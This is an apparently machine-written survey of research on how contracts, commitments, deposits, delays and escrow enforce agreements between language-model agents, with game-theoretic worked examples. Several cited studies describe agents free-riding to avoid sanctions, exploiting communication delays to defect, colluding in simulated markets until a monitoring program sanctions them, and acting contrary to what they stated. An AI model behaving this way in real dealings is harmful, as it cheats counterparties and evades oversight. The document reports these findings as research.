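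Removing the instruction to maximise profit did not change investment, and neither did rewriting the rules as ordinary business prose with no payoff formulas or mention of profit. One Opus seller still reasoned that "The $15k option doesn't bind." These checks rule out the profit instruction as the sole cause. However, each agent still acted as a firm's sales or procurement agent, and that role may be enough to suggest that it should seek profit. No version told the agents to honour the option price. Such an instruction might restore investment, just as telling agents not to breach first improved compliance in ContractSim.

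The prompts also said that the firms would never deal with each other again. Without that sentence, sellers still adapted only under the ordinary option. A third model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced almost the same pattern. One DeepSeek seller adapted without a contract because it expected the buyer to pay the full 22, but it received 1 and lost 7. Across the main games and these variations, only two of 5,194 sellers adapted where the equilibrium prediction was that they would not invest.

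A model might also remember from its training that options protect investment, without working out whether a particular option does. Yao and colleagues checked this by changing the numbers so that adapting would reduce the seller's profit. They did so in three ways:

- **The price is above the cost but below the unadapted value.** In one game, adapting cost 8, the unadapted unit was worth 14 and the option price was 10. The buyer would buy anyway, so adapting would waste 8.
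- **The price is above the unadapted value but below the cost.** In another game, the unadapted unit was worth 17, the option price was 21 and adapting cost 30. Adapting would secure a sale but lose 9.
- **The price is above the adapted value.** The buyer would never use the option, so the seller could not recover its cost.

Of the 185 sellers that reached the decision in such games, 184 did not adapt. The exception, an Opus seller, expected to renegotiate the price although its contract ruled this out. The sellers were therefore responding to the numbers, not just repeating a rule about options.

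In the last check, the seller named the price. Without a contract, every seller now adapted and asked for 21 or 22, and every buyer accepted. So the sellers were not simply refusing to invest unless a contract fixed the price in advance.

Adding the renegotiable option to this version reduced investment between the agents from 100% to zero, although the same contract increased investment between people. If the seller adapted, the buyer would use the option and pay only 15, leaving the seller with 7. If the seller didn't adapt, the buyer would let the option lapse, and the seller could charge about 10 for the basic unit. Sellers chose not to adapt. The option left them about 4 worse off and the buyers no better off.

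### What a one-off game leaves open

The ordinary option worked because the rules of the game made renegotiation impossible. Real firms would find renegotiation harder to rule out, because once the buyer has let the option lapse on an adapted unit, both sides would gain from agreeing on a new price.

Suppose the ban holds only with probability q. A buyer that lets the option lapse then gets nothing with probability q and otherwise pays 1 for a unit worth 22. It does better to use the option if

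7 > 21(1 − q),

which means that q must be above two thirds. Yao and colleagues tested only the two extremes, q = 0 and q = 1. Intermediate values would show whether agents start to invest near the predicted threshold.

Repeated dealing might also protect the seller, but only if the seller threatens to stop trading altogether. A threat to stop adapting would not persuade the buyer to keep paying 15, because the buyer earns 7 per deal at that price and 9 from an unadapted unit priced at 1. If the seller threatened to stop trading, the buyer would compare earning 7 in every period with earning 21 once and nothing afterwards. It would keep paying 15 if its discount factor δ were at least two thirds.

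Bargaining was also very limited, because one side made a single final offer and the agents could not exchange messages. Yao and colleagues cite laboratory evidence that promises and threats reduce hold-up between people. AI agents might respond to promises and threats too, since messages alone sharply raised cooperation for some models in the Hierarchical Game.

### Choosing a contract that depends on trust

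*The AI Agent's Dilemma* (Kirshner, Pan and Wu, 2025) examined which contracts models prefer in a game with moral hazard, where one party pays for effort that it cannot fully observe or verify. According to Yao and colleagues, models choosing a contract mostly preferred enforceable incentive contracts, whereas people often chose bonus contracts that depended on trust. Karakostas, Sonntag and Zizzo (2015) report that roughly 90% of employers preferred the bonus contract in the experiment by Fehr, Klein and Schmidt.

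The models' preference makes sense if they expect nobody to pay a voluntary bonus. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) reports that more deliberation moved the models in Kirshner and colleagues' study towards the equilibrium. But a model that hires people might do worse if it reasons the same way, because human workers made more effort under bonus contracts.

However, models do not always put their own payoff first. In Malenfant's own experiment, an agent could give up a reward and pay a fee to reveal a hazard that threatened another agent. When helping would leave the helper worse off but benefit the pair, Claude Fable 5 still helped in 98% of decisions and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46%. Both models answered every question about the payoffs correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol switched from never helping to always helping almost exactly where helping became profitable. The Claude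 models sometimes said they wanted to prevent an unsafe choice, a concern that does not arise when a buyer makes a low offer.

The three models in the hold-up study all reason before they answer, so its results may not apply to models that don't. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o cooperated excessively and responded little to incentives, while reasoning models such as o3-mini came closer to maximising their payoffs.

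Firms that use agents like Opus and Sol should therefore not assume that a contract will protect an investment just because it does so between people. A renegotiable option seems to work on people through their sense of what they are owed, and these agents showed almost no sign of such a sense. The mistake could be especially harmful to a person selling to an agent, though Yao and colleagues did not test that pairing. About two thirds of the human pairs invested under the renegotiable option. If a human seller invested and an agent buyer then offered 1, the seller would lose 7 by accepting or 8 by refusing.

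## Paid commitments and commitments with a right to leave

The seller in the hold-up game dealt with a single buyer, but in a bank run each depositor's best choice depends on what many others do. A commitment can therefore reassure the other depositors as well as bind the one who makes it. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) study such situations with FRAIL, a simulation of bank runs, debt rollover (where lenders either renew their loans or demand repayment) and crowdfunding. They tested seven models in self-play and ran every combination of model, setting and type of commitment five times.

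### Why a sound bank can fail

The simulated bank has 15 depositors with about 1 unit each, and the game lasts 12 rounds. A depositor gets 1 for withdrawing, or 1.114 for staying to the end if the bank survives. The bank holds 1.125 in cash and 15.075 in long-term assets, which pay 1.131 per unit at the end but only 0.85 if the bank sells them early.

If everyone stays, the bank can pay them all and keep a profit of about 1.5. If nine depositors withdraw, the bank has to sell 9.3 units of its assets at a loss to pay them. The remaining 5.8 units can't cover what it owes the other six depositors, so the bank fails and those six get about 0.82 each.

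A depositor that must make one final decision therefore chooses between a certain 1 and a gamble on 1.114 or 0.82. Withdrawing is better if the chance of survival is below about 61%. If all the depositors withdraw for this reason, they end up with a total of 13.9 instead of 16.7.

Unlike a player in the prisoner's dilemma, a depositor that expects the others to cooperate by staying does best by staying too. Both a run and no run are equilibria, so a commitment can help just by changing what the agents expect of one another.

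The borrower in the debt setting is even more fragile. It owes 1 unit to each of eight creditors, whose loans fall due in pairs in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7, but none of its assets mature before round 4. If both creditors in the first pair demand repayment, the borrower has to sell assets that would later have paid 2.6. Its remaining assets will pay 6.87, just short of the 6.89 it owes the other six creditors, so it defaults in the first round.

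Crowdfunding is less risky for backers because a failed campaign refunds everyone. Fifteen backers can each pledge 1 unit to a project that needs 14, and they get back 1.15 each if it launches. Pledged money earns no interest, so each backer would rather let the others pledge first.

### Three ways to commit

In the baseline, agents could not communicate and saw only summary figures from the previous round. Fu and colleagues compared this with three kinds of voluntary commitment. In the bank run, they worked as follows:

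| | Paid commitment | Unpaid agreement | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | The bank | The bank | The depositors |
| Payment to those who commit | Yes, if the bank survives | None | None |
| Leaving early | Impossible | One round's notice | Three rounds' notice, with no return |
| Who sees the commitments | Whoever the bank chooses to show | Signers see the total, and the bank may show it to others | Members see one another's deposits and may vote to announce the total |

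In FRAIL, software blocks withdrawals for as long as a commitment lasts. FRAIL therefore measures whether agents make commitments and what happens when they do, but not whether they would keep a commitment they could break.

All three kinds of commitment made success more likely:

| Outcome | No commitments | Paid | Unpaid agreement | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank survives | 23% | 54% | 71% | 74% |
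| Borrower repays everyone | 17% | 51% | 63% | 57% |
| Project launches | 77% | 97% | 86% | 86% |

Without commitments, 77% of the banks and 83% of the borrowers failed. Coalitions did best in bank runs and unpaid agreements did best in debt rollover, but the gap between the two was only one test run out of 35 in the first case and two in the second. The ranking is a little more convincing because it held when Fu and colleagues retested four of the models under easier and harder financial conditions.

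With coalitions, five models saved the bank in all 25 of their runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra saved it in one of their ten. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saved the bank in every run, even without commitments, but its borrowers always defaulted unless the creditors could form a coalition.

### Why paying for commitments achieved less

In the first two rounds, 30% of participants made a paid commitment, compared with 57% for unpaid agreements and 60% for coalitions. The payments benefited the participants but not the player who offered them (the bank, borrower or founder). The offering player's payoff stayed at about 0.35 on a normalised scale, the same as without commitments, but rose to 0.62 with unpaid agreements and 0.67 with coalitions.

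One reason is that promised payments count as debts. The bank can normally survive withdrawals of up to 8.48 units, so if seven depositors commit for free, the other eight can all leave without breaking it. If the bank instead promises 0.05 to each depositor that commits, seven commitments add 0.35 to its debts and lower that limit to about 6.9 units, so it needs nine commitments to be safe.

According to Fu and colleagues, this led the organisers to make few offers. Participation may therefore have been low because offers were scarce rather than because they were often declined. Dividing acceptances by offers would give a better measure of uptake.

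The paper concludes that communication matters more than compensation, but its evidence is mixed. Paid commitments produced the most crowdfunding launches, mainly because Claude Sonnet 5 launched all five of its projects with payments and none without them. When the researchers changed the financial conditions, paid commitments also achieved higher total payoffs than unpaid agreements in bank runs and than coalitions in debt rollover.

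### Why early commitments matter

When more than 45% of participants' funds were committed within the first three rounds, 82% of runs succeeded. When the share stayed at or below 10%, 37% did. This is partly arithmetic, since seven free commitments out of 15 are enough to keep the bank safe for as long as they last. With coalitions, depositors committed an average of 6.35 units in the first round, almost enough to protect the bank. Waiting longer to commit would often have been too late, because 26 of the 29 borrowers that failed without commitments did so before their first assets matured.

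Early commitments may also give other agents confidence. Depositors that had not committed put their chance of withdrawing at around 20% when coalitions were available, while without commitments the figure rose towards 53%. One Claude Sonnet 5 depositor gave the total amount committed as a reason to stay. But outsiders learned a coalition's total only if its members voted to announce it, so many may have been reacting to a healthier bank rather than to the commitments. Models inclined to stay anyway may also have been quicker to commit.

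The way agents made decisions could have exaggerated the problem. Each agent reported a probability of withdrawing, and the program used it to draw the agent's action at random. A depositor that reports 10% in every round has a 72% chance of leaving within 12 rounds. If all 15 depositors reported 10% every round, the bank would typically fail in about round 8. The depositors didn't know how many rounds there would be, so they could not allow for this. Their prompt also included a reminder that heavy withdrawals "may indicate elevated risk".

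Commitments remove this hazard because the program sets a committed agent's chance of withdrawing to zero. Fu and colleagues suggest a version in which agents choose their actions directly, which would show how much of the benefit remains.

### The effect of exit remains unclear

FRAIL varied payment, exit rights, information and the organiser together, so it can't isolate the effect of any one. Agents may have made fewer paid commitments because they could not leave, or because the bank offered so few. Coalitions and unpaid agreements both allowed exit, but they differed in who ran them, what members could see and how much notice members had to give. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanisms combine contract terms with more timely information. A cleaner experiment would have the same bank offer the same unpaid agreement with and without a right to leave.

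The right to leave a coalition also gave members limited protection in a bank run. The bank processes at most 3.75 units of withdrawals per round, so even the fastest run takes three rounds, but a member that asked to leave after seeing the first withdrawals would still be waiting when the bank failed.

FRAIL is a poor test of the prediction from Song and Han's model that a right to leave makes players more likely to commit but not more likely to cooperate. Players in that model could leave at once and were always tempted to defect, whereas depositors in FRAIL had a good reason to stay once they expected enough others to stay.

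### When agents choose to leave

Many experiments give agents no chance to leave. The prompt in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) includes the line "You CANNOT choose not to interact". In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), players could end a match and move on to a new opponent, but the study did not examine partner choice in depth. The network of partners in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026) changed after every round in the same way in all conditions, so the effect of those changes can't be measured.

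In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) ran a more carefully controlled test of leaving. Agents in three groups first played ten rounds of a game in which they shared points. Chen then continued each agent's history in several different ways and, in each version, offered the agent the chance to change groups for 3 of its 10 points. In the version without mistreatment, no agents accepted the offer for 13 of the 15 OpenAI models. When members of an agent's own group had mistreated it, between 92% and 100% of agents accepted for 14 of the 15 models.

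Agents' statements were a poor guide to their actions. When a rival group had mistreated them, GPT-4.1 and GPT-6 Astra agents never said they would leave, yet all of them paid to do so. Most agents that left joined the third group, which had not been involved.

These agents seem to have left mainly to escape bad treatment. In another experiment, Chen made 2,304 free offers to change groups when some groups were much richer than others. Eight of the 15 models refused every offer, and six more accepted at most 10%. Some models accepted more often when a richer group invited them. GPT-4o accepted 93% of these invitations, but several others accepted 3% or less.

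Unlike the players in Song and Han's model, Chen's agents mostly did not leave for a better outside option. But group membership carried no contractual obligation, and an agent that stays in a group despite having a better option might still abandon a supply contract for a higher bid. The experiment also did not test whether the threat of leaving made other members behave better.

Some agents prefer a group because it has no enforcement. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let o1-mini agents choose between groups with and without sanctions, one agent favoured the group without sanctions because it could "maximize my personal gains through free-riding without facing penalties". Letting agents choose their group can therefore weaken enforcement, though it can also protect them from bad partners.

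### Choosing partners by reputation

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) let 20 GPT-4o mini agents act on what they knew about one another. After each encounter, an agent wrote an assessment of its partner and decided whether to keep the connection, and agents could also gossip. The table shows how often they cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, and how often investments succeeded in a game where one agent proposed how to divide the returns and could later go back on the proposal.

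| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Investment game |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 17% |

Agents still formed a network of connections in the last condition, so a changing set of partners was not enough to sustain cooperation. Because the study had no condition in which agents had reputations but could not choose their partners, it can't establish how much partner choice contributed.

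Reputation was much less effective in CoopEval, where agents could not avoid a partner with a bad record. Partner choice may explain the difference, but the models and instructions also differed. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) criticises Ren and colleagues for including agents with altruistic instructions. The objection is fair if the aim is to show that selfish agents can cooperate by themselves, but the mixture is an advantage for studying partner choice.

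### Fees and deposits

No published experiment appears to charge language model agents a fee for entering a commitment. FRAIL includes paid commitments, but the agent that commits receives the money.

The closest evidence comes from a simulated market in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026). In one version, agents had to pay a fee to file a complaint and risked a penalty if it was false. The paper reports that the fee and the risk of a penalty discouraged them from using the system. In another version, agents could sign contracts with penalties for breach, but they saw the penalties as a risk and could trade without a contract. Agents breached 708 (21%) of the 3,330 contracts that fell due, and those that had paid a penalty became less willing to sign again. The study didn't vary the size of the fee, so it can't show how the size affects uptake.

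Unlike a fee, a deposit goes back to an agent that behaves well. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a game in which players may deposit money with an intermediary after each round, and the intermediary returns it at the end unless they break the agreed plan. The paper proves that these voluntary deposits can make cooperation an equilibrium even when the players know which round is the last.

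Suppose two firms play three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.9. Each deposits 0.3 after the first round and 0.8 after the second. If either defects or fails to deposit, both defect from then on. A firm that defected in the last round would gain 1 but lose its deposits of 1.1, so it cooperates. Defecting earlier would forfeit any deposit already made and end the cooperation. In present value, tying up the money costs each firm about 0.13, while cooperation is worth an extra 2.71.

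Spreading out the deposits keeps this cost lower than it would be with a bond posted before the first round, because the bond would tie up the money for longer. The scheme still relies on strong enforcement in one place, since it needs a reliable intermediary that can tell whether a player broke the plan.

Experiments with language models have mostly used deposits for purposes other than protecting agreements. *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, used them to break up collusion by confiscating an agent's deposit if another agent reported it for colluding. ContractSim would be a good place to test whether deposits can also protect an agreement. In the catering contract with a last payment of $6, a deposit of $7 would make withholding that payment unprofitable. The customer would have to make the deposit before the last delivery, while it still had a reason to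 keep the supplier's trust.

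## Delay between an action and the response to it

Delay can weaken an agreement before one party sees what the other has done, before a penalty takes effect, or before a promised benefit arrives. Researchers have varied how quickly people and language model agents can respond to each other's actions, and how much agents lose by waiting for a benefit when they bargain. They do not seem to have tested late penalties.

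### People who can respond within a second

Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, had pairs of students play the prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds at a time. Players could switch between cooperating and defecting whenever they liked, and points accumulated continuously. Each player earned 10 points if both cooperated throughout, and a player who cooperated throughout while their partner defected got 0. In other sessions, the 60 seconds consisted of eight equal subperiods, and players saw each other's choice only at the end of each one. The table shows the median share of time in which both players cooperated.

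| Payoff to a lone defector | Payoff if both defect | Continuous | Eight subperiods | One choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93.1% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89.0% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 90.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81.1% | 0% | 0% |

In the continuous game, players typically responded to a defection in 0.62 seconds, so the defector gained almost nothing. Most pairs cooperated until the last few seconds. When a player defected earlier, the pair usually went back to cooperating.

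Backward induction predicts defection from the start, because the game has a known end. To explain why people cooperate anyway, Friedman and Oprea propose that they will accept a plan very slightly worse than the best one. Let x be the payoff to a lone defector, y the payoff when both defect, and τ the reaction time as a share of the whole game. A player who never defects first loses at most (x + y − 10)τ compared with perfect timing. With x = 18 and y = 4, that is 0.12 points when τ is 0.01, but 1.5 points when τ is one eighth. A player who defects much too early loses far more, because cooperation ends for the rest of the game.

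With some further assumptions about when players defect, they predict that the median share of time spent in mutual cooperation will be

c = 1 − √2 × xτ/(10 − y).

For x = 18 and y = 4, this reaches zero when the lag is about 14 seconds. Friedman and Oprea tested the prediction by varying the number of subperiods in the game from two to 60. Cooperation fell almost linearly as the subperiods grew longer, and it never became established when they lasted 15 or 30 seconds. However, longer subperiods also make players wait longer to change their own choices, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the delay in seeing the other player's choice.

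### Language model agents on a slow connection

*Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) adapted this game for two language model agents connected to a server. Each agent chose an action once per simulated second for 60 seconds. Each received 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector received 5.

Every choice took between 0 and 20 seconds to reach the server, and it did not change the payoffs or become visible to the other agent until it arrived. With a delay of 5 seconds, a defection took effect 5 seconds after the agent chose it, and the other agent's retaliation took another 5 seconds to arrive. The defector collected the higher payoff in between. The prompts stated the delay and told the agents to maximise their own reward, but did not suggest exploiting the delay.

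Nishimoto and colleagues ran ten trials per condition with GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 and measured behaviour in the last 20 seconds. For both models, mutual cooperation was highest with no delay, fell substantially at 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20. Exploitation, in which one agent defected while the other cooperated, rose and then fell, while mutual defection hardly changed. One agent in the 5-second condition observed that its partner "didn't retaliate against my defection", took this as a sign of patience and defected again.

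The proposed explanation is based on these agents mostly copying each other's last action and quickly returning to cooperation. Without a delay, the threat of instant retaliation deters defection. With a moderate delay, an agent gains from defecting for a few seconds before its partner retaliates, and the two then keep exploiting each other in turn. A very long delay makes defection even more tempting, but each retaliation takes so long to arrive that these chains of exploitation are less common.

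To check this, Nishimoto and colleagues wrote a simple program. With probability p, an agent copies the action it last saw from its partner. Otherwise, it defects with probability α times the delay. With p at 0.8 or 0.9 and α at 0.1 or 0.2, the program largely reproduced the fall and recovery.

### Did the trials end too soon?

The same program points to a less interesting reason for the recovery. Suppose p is 0.9 and α is 0.1, both agents begin by cooperating, and each chooses afresh every second. The expected rate of mutual cooperation in the last 20 seconds then depends heavily on how long the trial lasts:

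| Delay | 60-second trial | Ten-minute trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 100% | 100% |
| 5 seconds | 47% | 25% |
| 10 seconds | 39% | Under 1% |
| 15 seconds | 56% | Under 1% |
| 20 seconds | 66% | Under 1% |

An agent can copy a defection only after seeing it. In a one-minute trial with a 20-second delay, the choices that take effect in the last 20 seconds were made between seconds 20 and 40. At that point each agent had seen only what the other chose in the first 20 seconds, so defections had time to pass between the agents only once. In a ten-minute trial, defections have time to spread, and the recovery disappears.

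The language models' limited memory may also have played a part. Their prompts listed only the changes of the past 15 seconds. With a 20-second delay, a defection had dropped off the list by the time the retaliation against it took effect, so an agent could not have connected the two. This might have broken the chain of retaliation. Longer trials with a longer memory would show whether the recovery is real. The experiments with people give little reason to expect a recovery, since cooperation in them did not return even with a 30-second lag.

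The initial fall in cooperation is more credible because it appeared in both models and agrees with the human results. Its size is uncertain because there were so few trials. Nishimoto and colleagues also gave both agents the same personality, with the highest possible scores for agreeableness and neuroticism and the lowest for conscientiousness. The proposed explanation depends on agents forgiving quickly, which agreeable agents do. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at allowing for a delay they know about.

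### Waiting before responding

Retaliation that arrives after the other agent has returned to cooperation can look like a new attack. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) describes a 30-round game in which one agent defected in round 6 to "probe the opponent's strategy". After that, each agent copied the other's previous action, so one returned to cooperation just as the other retaliated. By round 20 both had given up on cooperation, and they defected until the end. In another game, agents that could send messages also began defecting, but after two rounds they told each other that they wanted to cooperate and mostly did so from then on. These are only two games, and neither had a delay longer than the usual one round.

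In theoretical work, Fudenberg and colleagues avoid such confusion by having players wait before they respond. If news of an action takes at most K rounds to arrive, the players treat the game as K + 1 separate games, which the paper calls threads. Suppose two firms trade monthly and may need up to two months to learn what the other did. The deals in January, April, July and October form one thread, those in February, May, August and November another, and the rest a third. If one firm cheats in January, the other responds in April, when both are certain to know what happened in January. The other two threads continue as before.

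Deals within a thread are further apart in time, so later losses count for less. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation requires the same δ, about 0.79, as when a defection goes unseen for three rounds. Waiting therefore requires no extra patience if news always takes the full two months, but it wastes time whenever news arrives sooner. The players must also know which round each piece of news refers to. Nobody appears to have tested whether language model agents would cooperate more if they followed this plan.

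A principal might also have many agents in different places, so that news of cheating takes time to travel between them. *Cooperation Under Network-Constrained Communication* (Mordo, Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) derives a sufficient condition for cooperation in this situation, based on the number of locations and the network's diameter (the distance between the two locations furthest apart).

In theory, waiting can improve cooperation when information about a partner's actions is unreliable. Evdokimov and Rahman (2014), in *Cooperative Institutions*, tested this with 248 students, who never saw their partner's actions, only a signal that moved every 0.15 seconds. The signal went up 75% of the time if both players cooperated and 50% of the time otherwise. A single downward move is weak evidence of defection. But 100 moves should include about 25 downward ones if both players cooperate and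 about 50 if either defects throughout, so players who judge a whole block at once will rarely punish an innocent partner. Evdokimov and Rahman calculate that two players who respond only to the signal can earn a combined total of at most 20 points per move when they see it live, but more than 29 out of a possible 30 when they see it in blocks of 100.

The students did the opposite, cooperating about 10 percentage points less when the signal was shown in 15-second blocks, from a baseline of 56%. Most of the difference was already present in their first choices, before any retaliation could have been late. People may trust a partner less when they know they will be unable to watch, and an agent whose prompt mentions a delay could react the same way.

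### Late penalties

No published experiment appears to vary the time between a language model agent's breach and its penalty. In the simulated town built by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, a proven report led to an immediate sanction, and only the chance of proof changed. Yet research on crime has long treated the speed of punishment as a separate part of deterrence. *The Optimal Deterrence of Crime* (2019) lists it alongside certainty and severity.

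The closest evidence comes from a market in which penalties built up in stages. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), pairs of language model agents ran competing firms that could collude by each taking over the market for one product. A monitoring program responded to signs of collusion with a warning, then a fine and finally a suspension. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without any rules and in 5.6% with these sanctions, while a written ban with no sanctions made no reliable difference. Agents can therefore respond to a system of sanctions even when the first detected offence brings only a warning. But the experiment didn't compare different timing rules, so it can't show how long sanctions could be delayed and still deter collusion.

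Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' condition for deterrence also leaves out part of the effect of delay. It requires the expected penalty to be at least as large as the extra profit from one round of collusion. If the firms collude for five rounds before a fine arrives, they earn five rounds of extra profit, so the fine has to be about five times as large to deter them.

A direct test would have to separate two reasons why a late penalty might fail. If an agent could leave before the penalty arrives, or if its prompt gives a discount factor below 1, delay lowers the expected penalty, so a payoff maximiser would breach more often. If neither is true, a fine of 4 reduces the agent's total payoff by the same amount whether it arrives now or in twelve rounds. An agent that breached more often under delay in that case would be showing impatience of its own or losing track of the pending penalty.

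### The cost of waiting for a deal

A benefit can arrive late because the other side performs late or because the parties take a long time to agree. CT-Bench includes the first kind of delay, since players promise to pay for each other's later moves, but it does not vary the length of the delay. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studied the second kind in 9,840 negotiations between agents.

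A seller and a buyer had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. Each unit cost 30 to make and sold to consumers for 60. Only the buyer knew whether demand would average 80 units or 40. Both agents knew each side's discount factor per round. Agreeing in round three instead of round one reduced a side's profit by about a fifth if its factor was 0.9, and by more than four fifths if its factor was 0.4.

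In Liang and Xu's main experiment, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each negotiated with copies of themselves. They reached agreement 98.9% of the time, on terms that captured 95.4% of the available profit. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium, and after discounting for delay they kept only 66.2%. The providers' strongest models agreed on better terms than the weakest ones (98.9% of the available profit against 91.0%) but took half a round longer. After discounting, both groups kept about 65%.

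The agents responded to the loss from waiting, but not enough. They took an average of 3.39 rounds when both discount factors were 0.9, 2.63 when the buyer's was 0.4, and 4.02 when the prompts didn't mention discounting.

A firm that delegates a negotiation can tell its agent to be more or less patient than the firm is. Liang and Xu call the discount factor in the prompt strategic patience, and the firm's real cost of delay economic patience. In bargaining theory, the more patient side gets a better price because it can hold out longer. To find out whether firms should exaggerate their patience, Liang and Xu set the discount factor in one agent's prompt to 0.4, 0.7 or 0.9, kept the other agent's at 0.9, and calculated what the outcome would be worth to a firm with a given real discount factor.

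| Firm's real discount factor | Best prompt for sellers | Best prompt for buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 for all nine models | 0.9 for four models, lower for five |
| 0.7 | 0.9 for seven models, 0.7 for two | 0.7 for four models, 0.9 for three, 0.4 for two |

Sellers with a real discount factor of 0.7 therefore usually gained by exaggerating their patience. Buyers had no simple rule. With a real discount factor of 0.9, a firm buying through GPT-4o-mini earned 278 more on average by telling the model that its discount factor was 0.7, a large gain given that the average deal could generate a total profit of at most about 1,560. Across all the models and conditions, using the best prompt instead of the truthful one earned buyers an average of about 75 more and sellers about 18 more. These averages are probably too high, because Liang and Xu picked the best of three prompts and measured its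 advantage in the same negotiations.

The experiment also made exaggeration unusually easy. The other agent's prompt presented the stated discount factor as a fact, so a firm could commit itself to holding out without giving anything up and be certain that the other side would believe it. A real trading partner would have only the agent's word for it. If both firms exaggerated, their agents would probably take longer to agree, and the delay would leave both firms worse off. Liang and Xu did not work out what firms would do if each chose its prompt with the other's choice in mind.

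## What enforces agreements between deployed agents

When agents trade in real markets, the likelihood and timing of a penalty depend on how they pay, who judges the work and whether anyone can find their principals afterwards, whereas in an experiment the researcher sets both. The table compares the main ways to enforce agreements. A payment mandate is a signed permission that limits what an agent may spend. A chargeback is a card payment that the buyer's bank reverses after a complaint.

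| Form | What p depends on | Cost | Delay | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant payment | Nothing compels delivery | Very low | None | The seller can leave with the money |
| Payment mandate | Blocks overspending but not non-delivery | Setting the limits | None | As above |
| Card payment | Whether the bank accepts the complaint | Card fees | Often weeks or months | The bank can act without the seller's consent |
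| Escrow | The evaluator's accuracy and honesty | Platform and evaluation fees | Until a decision or expiry | A seller that leaves goes unpaid |
| Deposit | Whoever decides that a breach occurred | Money tied up | Until a decision | Leaving doesn't recover the deposit |
| Reputation | Whether honest reviews reach later customers | Lost future business | Builds up over later deals | A new identity erases the record |
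| Contract law | Whether the victim can find and afford to sue the principal | Legal fees | Months or years | The principal may stay liable after the agent shuts down |
| Proof-Carrying Contracts (proposed) | Whether the contract covers the breach | Writing the contract and finding proofs | The check comes before the act | The agent can still stop working |

### Payments and refunds

Some agents pay through x402, a protocol for buying online services such as data or computing. The agent requests a service, the seller's server replies with a price, and the agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) counted 136.7 million x402 settlements worth $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each. Ordinary software can also use x402, so some of these payments may not have come from agents.

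x402 payments are instant and final. Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, argue that this suits metered services but not purchases that the seller delivers later, such as travel bookings. They work for XDC AI and propose a protocol of their own, which would hold the payment until delivery and allow refunds. For payments of 32 cents, finality may not matter much, because a buyer can stop after the first bad answer.

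A payment mandate can stop an agent from spending $500 when its principal allowed $50, but it can't help if the agent spends the permitted $50 on a report that never arrives. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 12 systems and standards for trade between agents, found that the payment protocols x402, AP2 and MPP authorise payments without establishing that the seller did the work.

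A buyer who pays by card may get a refund through a chargeback, but a dishonest buyer can also dispute a purchase that arrived as promised. Mastercard Agent Pay already lets agents pay by card within limits set by their principals. In another survey titled *SoK*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) point out that the card network authorises each payment separately, which makes cards a poor fit for frequent small payments.

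### Escrow released by an evaluator

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, describes an escrow for agents. A client names an evaluator and puts the payment into escrow. The provider submits its work, and the evaluator either approves it, which releases the payment to the provider, or rejects it, which returns the payment to the client. The client can't withdraw the payment from escrow before the job expires.

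This protects the client and the provider from each other but leaves both dependent on the evaluator. The standard has no appeals or dispute window. If the evaluator hasn't decided by the expiry date, the client can reclaim the full payment even if the provider delivered good work. The standard also lets the client act as its own evaluator, so the client could take the work and refuse to pay.

The standard doesn't require a fee. One implementation, described in *ERC-8183 Agentic Commerce*, charges 1% when a job is completed. Developers of a test-network project report in the *ERC-8183* discussion forum that they replaced a proportional evaluation fee with a fixed one for small jobs.

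The reference code published with the standard pays the evaluator's fee only when the evaluator approves the work, which gives the evaluator a financial incentive to approve bad work. The administrator can also change the fees while a job is in progress, and can set them as high as the whole payment.

Other systems have similar weaknesses. None of the 12 that Sun and colleagues assessed fully supported the guarantee that approved work meets the agreed requirements. Seven supported it partly or under extra assumptions, and five did not support it.

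### A $50 purchase

Suppose an agent orders a market report for $50. The report is worth $70 to the agent's principal. The provider spends $30 to produce a good report or $2 to produce a worthless one. When the evaluator approves the report, the escrow service takes a 1% platform fee and $1.50 for the evaluation, leaving the provider with $48.

The evaluator approves 30% of worthless reports and rejects 15% of good ones. The provider saves $28 by cheating, so the enforcement condition becomes

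(1 − 0.30 − 0.15) × 48 > 28.

The left side is only 26.4, so a payoff-maximising provider cheats, even though the escrow service itself never fails.

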